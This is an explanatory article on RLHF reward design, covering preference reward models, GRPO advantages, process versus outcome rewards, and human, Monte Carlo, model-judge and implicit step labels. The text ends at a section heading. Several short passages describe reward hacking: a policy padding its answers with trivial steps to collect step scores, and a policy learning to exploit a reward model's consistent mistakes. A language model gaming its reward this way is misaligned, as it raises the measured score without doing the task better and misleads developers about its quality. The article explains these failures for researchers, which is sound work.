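# Combining process and outcome rewards in RLHF, and the choice between human and AI feedback data

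## How RLHF turns feedback into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own outputs. Before this training, the model has mostly learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, which does not by itself make it useful. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model, given the question "What is the capital of France?", may continue with more questions about capitals. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes the first model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

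This training improves the policy only in ways that the reward measures. Developers who build rewards at scale want to score individual reasoning steps as well as the final answer, but a policy can learn to collect step scores without reasoning any better. They also need many labels. Human labels are expensive and noisy, while labels from an AI model are cheap but carry that model's biases.

### From comparisons to a reward

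*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the basic RLHF loop before it was applied to chatbots. A policy acted in an environment, a person compared pairs of short segments of its behaviour, and supervised learning fitted a reward function to the person's choices. The policy then trained on the predicted reward while the person continued to make comparisons.

OpenAI's researchers applied the same idea to instruction-following in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine sampled responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs (two responses to one prompt,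 with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. This design relies mainly on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

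A comparison is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality and that the better response wins more often the larger the gap:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal quality, the probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the quality of $y_w$ is higher by 1, and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

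To build the reward model $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then choose $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

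The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

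### Training the policy, with a penalty for drift

The obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest reward it can get. The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to responses from roughly the starting model. A policy that moves far from that model can reach responses that the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

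The policy $\pi$ answers a prompt $x$, drawn from a distribution $\rho$, with a response $y$ drawn from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes 2.3 to that average. The coefficient $\beta$ converts the divergence into units of reward, and lowering it lets training move the policy further from the reference model to increase the reward.

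The policy produces its response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training has to decide which tokens to make more likely. It does so through the advantage, a measure of how much better an output scored than some baseline. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The InstructGPT team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which obtains its baseline from a value function, typically another model about as large as the policy. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed that extra model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

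$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Response $i$ has reward $r_i$, and all its tokens receive the same advantage $A_i$. If one of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right response an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If two of the four were right, the right responses would get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

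If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, none stands out and there is nothing to learn from the group. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a right response a larger advantage when right responses are rare. In groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single right response gets an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 when half the group is right. Some researchers drop the division to remove this effect. Lambert notes a drawback to dropping it, since prompts with one rare success are often the hardest and may be the ones most worth learning from.

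GRPO also moved the drift penalty. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward at each token, while *DeepSeekMath* puts it directly in the training loss, with $\beta$ at 0.04, so that the advantage depends only on reward. More recent work often drops the penalty when the reward comes from a rule rather than a learned model. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. This is reasonable because the penalty exists largely to protect against errors in a learned reward, and an answer checker makes fewer errors.

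### Outcome, process and verifiable rewards

An outcome reward is one score for a whole response. The preference scores above are outcome rewards, though in work on reasoning the term usually means a score for the final answer. A process reward scores the reasoning, usually with one number per step. Models trained to estimate these two rewards are called outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs). A verifiable reward is an outcome reward computed by a rule, for example by matching a known answer or running a program against tests.

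A small problem shows how process and outcome rewards differ. Turf for a square garden with 4-metre sides costs £2 per square metre, plus £5 for delivery, so the total is £37.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verifiable reward | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Area: 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 32 + 5 = 37 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slip in arithmetic | Area: 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 34 | 34 + 5 = 39 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
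| Right answer, wrong step | Area is the sum of the sides: 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 32 + 5 = 37 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last solution confuses area with perimeter, which are numerically equal for a square of side 4. A rule that checks for 37 therefore gives it the same reward as the sound solution. An ORM gives a probability instead of a strict 0 or 1, but it has the same flaw if its training labels come from the same check. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this flaw in their own ORM in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

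In the table's process rewards, a step scores 1 only if it and every step before it are correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled their data this way, asking annotators for the first major mistake and marking every step from there on as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains the reason for this, which is that later steps inherit the error, so their own correctness is no longer well defined. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. If each step were judged on its own, the perimeter solution would score 0, 1, 1, because 16 × 2 is 32. Some systems add up the step scores, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward. This flawed solution would then get 2 points out of 3 if each step were judged on its own, but 0 under the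 table's convention.

Researchers also use "ORM" more loosely than the definition suggests. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. Their model produces a score at each step, but all its training labels come from the outcome.

Estimates of how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning vary widely. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students examine solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right in 117 cases, but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those. They judged it sound in none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found right answers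 with bad reasoning to be extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems.

Differences in grading probably explain part of the gap. Guo and colleagues counted a guess from a pattern as a failure even when it was right, which is close to the standard for a written proof. Wang and colleagues had a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each solution with a reference, and a model may miss gaps that a trained reader would catch. They also explain that a lucky guess is much less likely when a problem has a huge range of possible answers than when the choice is between A and B, a point that matters beyond mathematics. When they tested models on picking the better of two responses, a right choice often came with a flawed critique, at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a much smaller model built for judging. An outcome check is therefore weakest when an AI labeller labels preference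 pairs.

### Credit, exploitation and the supply of labels

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps of a response are responsible for its result. With an outcome reward, GRPO does no credit assignment and gives every step of a response the same advantage. In the arithmetic example above, the correct first step gets the same negative advantage as the error that follows, and the perimeter mistake gets the same positive advantage as the correct steps after it. Over many samples these misassignments partly cancel, because good steps appear more often in good solutions, but the signal for any one step is weak.

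Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. If a system gives one point per correct step and adds the points up, a policy can score higher by splitting the same calculation into ten trivial steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to hack when badly specified.

Verifiable rewards offer fewer openings of this kind, but they have other limits. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they usually need problems with accessible correct answers, and that many of them give feedback only at the end of a solution. Rules also can't measure whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, which is one of Lambert's examples.

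Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a model that provides the preference labels or scores, and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise, which is random error, but does not remove bias, which is systematic.

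Scoring each step of a solution requires more labels than scoring only its final answer. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions, about six per solution, after discarding around a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for their PRM800K dataset. An annotator who looks only for the first mistake makes fewer decisions, but still has to follow every line up to it. Outcome labels for the same solutions needed no annotators, because a program could compare the final answers with the known ones. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the step labels, so they paid people for them. A developer who wants step scores for millions of new solutions must either find many more annotators or have a model do the labelling. The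 same choice between human and AI labels arises for every preference pair that no rule can settle.

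## Where scores for individual steps come from

Developers can get scores for individual steps in four ways. Two of them assess whether each step is correct: developers can pay people to label the steps or prompt a strong model to judge them. The other two estimate whether the solution will end in the right answer. Developers can have a model finish a solution many times from each step and count the right answers, which gives Monte Carlo labels, or they can train a model on final answers alone and calculate step scores from its probabilities.

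| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Solutions, with the known answer | A label for each step up to the first mistake | Hours of skilled reading | Disagreement over borderline steps |
| Monte Carlo | Solutions, the known answer and a model to complete them | The share of completions that succeed from each step | Dozens of extra generations per solution | Credit for mistakes that the model can repair, blame for sound steps in hard problems |
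| Model judge | Solutions and grading instructions, sometimes the known answer | A label for each step, often with a reason | A careful reading by a large model | Mistakes that the judge misses consistently |
| Outcomes only | Solutions and the known answer | A score for each token or step | Training and running another language model | Credit for any step that tends to precede a right answer |

### People

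Human step labels came first. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a now-outdated 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy to imitate human-written solutions line by line and another by reinforcing any reasoning that reached the right answer. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the two copies had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for the imitating copy and 23.5% for the outcome-trained copy. But among solutions with right answers, raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating copy's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained copy's.

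Annotators, who could see a reference solution, marked the first step that was false or that a solver would have to undo. The team trained a PRM on these marks and an ORM on answer checks, then used each to choose among 96 solutions from the copy trained by imitation. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% of the PRM's and 4.4% of the ORM's contained flawed reasoning. The ORM agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warned that this may not hold in subjects where bad reasoning often leads to an acceptable result. They also started the PRM from the ORM's weights because the human dataset was small, so the two models were not independent.

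The disagreement between raters was larger than the gap between the two reward models. The process reward model's 3.5% error rate is an average over raters. It falls to 0.5% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and rises to 6.5% if one rater is enough.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a much larger scale in 2023, using solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The team collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, and trained on the 800,000 or so that remained after it removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the team's own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. Further checks during the work caught labellers whose quality slipped. Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because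 seeing one might have biased them towards one route. They could mark a step neutral if it was ambiguous, for example if it was technically valid but a poor idea.

The team chose solutions for labelling in ten rounds. In each round it sampled many solutions, ranked them with the latest PRM, and sent labellers the highest-ranked ones that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must be overrating at least one step in such a solution, whereas labels on obvious failures would have taught it little. Only 14% of the labelled solutions had correct final answers, though 73% of the labelled steps were correct. The team also simulated this selection with smaller models, using its large PRM in place of the labellers, and estimated that the method made labelling 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. In the simulation, retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable and brought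 no further gain.

Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, while the ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the vote. However, the ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's, which consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. For a fairer comparison, the team trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, although these labels came from the large PRM rather than from people.

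Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between step and outcome labels on GSM8K to scale, since in their own data a few step labels also worked about as well as many outcome labels. They used the PRM only to select finished solutions and never trained a policy on its scores. The models in both studies are now outdated, but researchers still compare automatic labels against the human labels in PRM800K.

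### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labellers by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label step $s_i$, they gave a second model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it write the rest $N$ times. If $a_j$ is the answer from completion $j$ and $a^*$ is the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

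$$\text{soft}(s_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*],\qquad \text{hard}(s_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. The team used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions and trained its PRM on the hard labels.

This takes no human time but a lot of computing. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ten-step solution, where eight completions per step require 80 extra generations. Completions from later steps are shorter, so if each finished solution is as long as the original, the 80 generations contain as much text as 36 full solutions. An outcome label for the same solution requires no extra text.

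The labels also go wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer repairs or sidesteps the mistake one time in ten. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is

$$1-0.9^8 = 0.57,$$

so the hard label marks this bad step as good 57% of the time. With four completions the figure would be 34%, and with 16 it would be 81%. The *Math-Shepherd* team saw the same pattern when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and became less accurate with more, which they put down to false positives.

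The opposite error happens on hard problems. If a step is correct but the completer can finish the problem only one time in ten, eight completions will all fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will get a hard label of "bad". Soft labels don't solve this, because the correct step and the incorrect one both have a true success rate of 0.1. The error is a bias, so running more completions measures that rate more precisely but still doesn't distinguish the two steps.

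A stricter threshold does not help either. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team raised the required success rate in increments of one-eighth, and their PRMs got worse as it rose. A likely reason is that strict thresholds reject sound steps in hard problems. A correct step with a 40% success rate almost always passes if one success in eight is enough, but fails 83% of the time if five are needed. The team recommends accepting a step if it has at least one success.

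Monte Carlo labelling misses some mistakes whatever threshold is used. In the garden problem from the previous section, a solution that confuses area with perimeter still gets 16, and any competent completer will then reach the right total of £37. Monte Carlo labelling would therefore mark all three steps as good.

Even so, the labels proved useful. *Math-Shepherd* trained a small model, Mistral-7B, with a PRM score after every step, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when trained with an ORM. When reward models were used to choose among many solutions to MATH problems, the paper's PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* suggests this is because its dataset was four times larger and its solutions resembled those of the open models being tested, whereas PRM800K contains solutions by a version of GPT-4. Human labels such as PRM800K's are expensive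 to renew each time the policy changes.

### Model judges

A judge reads a solution and grades each step directly, without completing anything. To see how this compares, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source and gave them two tests. One was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators have located the first error, if there is one. A PRM must name that step, or report that the solution has no error. Its score on each of four problem sets is

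$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on sound ones. A PRM that never reports an error therefore scores zero. The other test was best-of-8, in which the PRM chooses one of eight solutions and gets a point if the final answer is right. The two middle columns below show ProcessBench's hardest problem set, Omni-MATH.

| Training labels | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH errors located | Omni-MATH sound solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
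|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 30% | 86% | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22% | 95% | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12% | 54% | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4% | 95% | 64.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest training examples and they covered only MATH problems. The PRM trained on the judge's labels seldom rejected a sound solution but missed most errors. Of the two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo data, the one using the older dataset accepted nearly everything, while the one using the Qwen team's own data rejected almost half of the sound solutions and still missed most errors.

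The cleanest comparison is between the judge's labels and the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels, because only those two sets covered the same solutions. The human labels' lead could partly reflect how carefully OpenAI chose what to label. It also depends on the judge, which was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 model that scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the same tests, well above any PRM in the study, and judges have improved a great deal since. The human labels' lead is therefore weak evidence that they would beat labels from a current judge.

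The results are different on best-of-8. Monte Carlo labels score highest, the judge and human labels are 0.4 points apart, and a majority vote beats all four PRMs with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the test checks only the final answer, and the policy often reached right answers through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that marks such solutions down gains nothing over one that overlooks the flaws, and it loses a point if it chooses a wrong answer instead. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels caught 28% of these, and the one trained on the older Monte Carlo labels caught 1%.

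Many public PRMs had also come to work much like ORMs. In four of those the team examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in over 40% of responses, and the lowest score largely determines which solution is chosen. This accounts for the apparent conflict with *Math-Shepherd*, where Monte Carlo labels beat PRM800K, because that comparison also counted correct final answers.

### Cleaning automatic labels

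The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. This probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. A judge misses errors that look plausible, while a completer repairs errors or fails to solve hard problems, so they rarely pick the same wrong step.

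The team then applied the filter to three million examples and kept half. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on this data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label the data. In best-of-8 selection, it scored 67.6% and beat the majority vote. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. The method is wasteful because the developer has to produce both kinds of label and then discard at least half of the results. Filtering also leaves in any error that both labeling methods miss, such as a perimeter mistake that the judge fails to catch.

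*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic step labels with human judgement while training models to write tests that expose bugs in programs. The team kept only the solutions where their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the Monte Carlo labels on every step, which left 23,100 of 55,200. They reviewed 450 step labels by hand and left 404 of them, about 90%, unchanged. That figure reflects the whole automatic pipeline, not the judge alone. The reviewers were also correcting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. The process reward model trained on the filtered labels matched the reviewers' corrected labels on only 77% of steps.

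*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) relied on a judge alone to score steps. The policy answered questions by searching an encyclopedia several times, and the judge, QwQ-32B, graded each step while able to see the right answer. It was told to mark a step bad unless the step made a verifiable contribution. The researchers graded 50 solutions and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. Chance alone would produce substantial agreement, because the judge marked 64% of steps in the full dataset as good, and two graders who each marked steps good at that rate at random would agree about 54% of the time.

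Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade 500 samples under the same instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 overall and 0.82 for final answers, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. They attribute the low figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds anything useful. The disagreement did little harm because reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of their training data, and most of the rest were searches. In mathematics, nearly every step is a reasoning step. Mathematical steps are easier to check, but agreement on a search task is still weak evidence of how closely graders would agree on them.

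Judges have their own biases, as do models that label whole responses, so Ding and colleagues tried to clean Monte Carlo labels without a judge. They first compared the labels with the human annotations in ProcessBench. The labels placed the error too early on questions that the completer rarely solved, because it tended to fail even from sound steps. When the completer usually solved a question, it often repaired the original mistake and failed only after further mistakes, so the labels placed the error too late, though usually not by much.

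Their method, SCAN, uses the completer's success rate on the whole question, which they call self-confidence. If the completer usually solves a question, SCAN accepts its right-answer solutions as sound without checking their steps, and runs completions only on its wrong-answer solutions. This is where most of the savings come from. It then adjusts the labels near the apparent error:

$$\hat y_t=\min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\,1\right)$$

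Here $c_t$ is the success rate of completions from step $t$, and $SC(q)$, the completer's self-confidence, is its success rate on question $q$ from the start. If the completer solves a question 80% of the time but succeeds only 40% of the time after a certain step, that step gets a label of 0.5. Dividing by self-confidence makes labels from strong and weak completers comparable. SCAN uses these soft labels for the two steps before the apparent error, because the real error may be there, and hard labels for earlier steps.

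Ding and colleagues used SCAN to label 101,000 examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A process reward model (PRM) trained on them averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, about level with one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Labelling took 6% of the computation usually needed for Monte Carlo labels. Adding 97,000 examples from two other models raised the score to 59.1. On the benchmark's hard Omni-MATH problems, the higher-scoring model located 38% of errors, more than the PRM trained on human labels, but it accepted only 53% of sound solutions, compared with that model's 86%. As a training reward, it would often penalise correct work on such problems. This may be because SCAN gets its labels from questions that the completer can already solve.

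### Step scores without step labels

It is also possible to get step scores from a reward model that has only ever trained on outcomes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) does this by building the outcome reward from two language models:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed, $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. A response gets a high reward if $\pi_\phi$ finds it more likely than the reference model does. To train $\pi_\phi$, developers can treat $\sigma(r_\phi)$ as the predicted probability that the final answer is right, and minimise the cross-entropy loss

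$$-\,\ell\,\log\sigma(r_\phi)-(1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the outcome reward splits into one term per step:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}$$

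Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\pi_\phi$ assigns the steps of a three-step solution 1.5, 0.4 and 0.9 times the probability that the reference model does. The steps' rewards are then 0.41, −0.92 and −0.11, which add up to −0.62. This total corresponds to an estimated 35% chance that the solution is right, and the middle step lowers that estimate the most. The same calculation works for single tokens.

Any sum has terms, so it is fair to ask why these ones should mean anything. The answer comes from imagining every way in which the reference model could finish the solution after step $t$, and averaging $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over those endings:

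$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ending}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\right]=\frac{\pi_\phi(s_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{\le t}\mid x)}\sum_{\text{endings}}\pi_\phi(\text{ending}\mid x,s_{\le t})=\frac{\pi_\phi(s_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{\le t}\mid x)}$$

The reference model's probabilities for the endings cancel, and the remaining sum is 1 because it covers all possible endings. Taking the logarithm of the result and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $r_1+\dots+r_t$, the total of the step rewards so far. This total is therefore a kind of average of the outcome reward over all possible endings, and each step's reward is how much the step changes that average. A soft Monte Carlo label estimates something very similar by generating endings. The implicit reward doesn't require generating them, but it has the same flaw, because a wrong step that usually leads to a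 right answer is still rewarded.

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, applies this idea during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME keeps updating the reward model $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest responses, using only labels that mark each outcome as right or wrong. The reward model can therefore adapt as the policy's writing changes, which a fixed set of step labels cannot do. But the developer has to train and run another language model alongside the policy.

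The evidence for implicit rewards is mixed. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that they outperformed other reward models on MATH and took less effort to develop, and that adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no improvement. But they are poor at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two public PRMs of this type, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. Even on GSM8K, both rejected more than half of the sound solutions.

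How well these PRMs choose answers depends heavily on how the developer combines their step scores. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores, EurusPRM-Stage2 chose a correct answer from eight candidates on 83.4% of MATH problems. Ding and colleagues used the lowest step score instead and got 86.7% with the same PRM and policy. Majority voting did slightly better than either method.

Other methods in this family replace step labels with indirect evidence. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes FreePRM, which infers step labels from the final answer; SPARE, which generates them using a reference solution; and AURORA, which combines the results of several prompts and then checks them in reverse. Ding and colleagues instead group AURORA with methods that copy the judgement of large models, so "label-free" can simply mean that no person wrote the labels.

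Most of these methods still require known answers, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) removes that requirement too. Its method, uPRM, has a language model read a batch of solutions together and judge where the first error in each one is, then trains a PRM on those judgments. The resulting PRM may trail the best supervised ones on ProcessBench, but it was competitive with them at choosing solutions and as a reward for reinforcement learning. If this result holds up, a ProcessBench score is an incomplete guide to how useful a PRM will be in training, just as a best-of-8 score is an incomplete guide to whether it can find errors.

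The approach could extend step scores to problems that have no answer key, but it works only if the base model can fit the whole batch into its context and judge the solutions sensibly. Without human labels or known answers, nothing outside the base model corrects its consistent mistakes, and a policy trained on the scores may learn to exploit them.

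## Combining process and outcome scores for a whole response

GRPO gives each response a single advantage, so the simplest way to use step scores with it is to reduce them to one process score per response and combine that score with the outcome reward. This discards information that per-step credit methods try to keep about which steps were good, but it needs few changes to the training code.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that step scores are usually combined by taking their sum or mean. Using the sum encourages padding with extra steps. Using the minimum avoids this but depends on a single score, which may be the PRM's mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three within one training method. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.7% with the mean, 50.9% with the minimum and 50.6% with the sum. Instead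 of scoring steps, some teams have a model judge the reasoning as a whole against a rubric, or written list of criteria.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one problem. Two are right, one through sound reasoning (process score 1) and one through careless reasoning (0.5). Two are wrong, one careless (0.5) and one polished (1). The outcomes are then (1, 1, 0, 0) and the process scores (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The advantages depend on how the developer combines them:

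| Training signal | Right, sound | Right, careless | Wrong, careless | Wrong, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Process only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, half process | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Weighted sum, 90% process | 1.19 | −0.76 | −1.19 | 0.76 |
| Product | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Separate normalisation, whole group | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
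| Separate normalisation, process among right answers only | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Filtering, one right and one wrong kept | 1 | dropped | −1 | dropped |

Polished wrong answers occur in practice. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a policy that was asked to maximise $\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$ over positive numbers. It assumed that all four variables were equal and answered 0.75, when the maximum is about 0.81. The rest of the argument was tidy, and the paper's PRM gave the response 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong answers to that problem.

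### Training on one score alone

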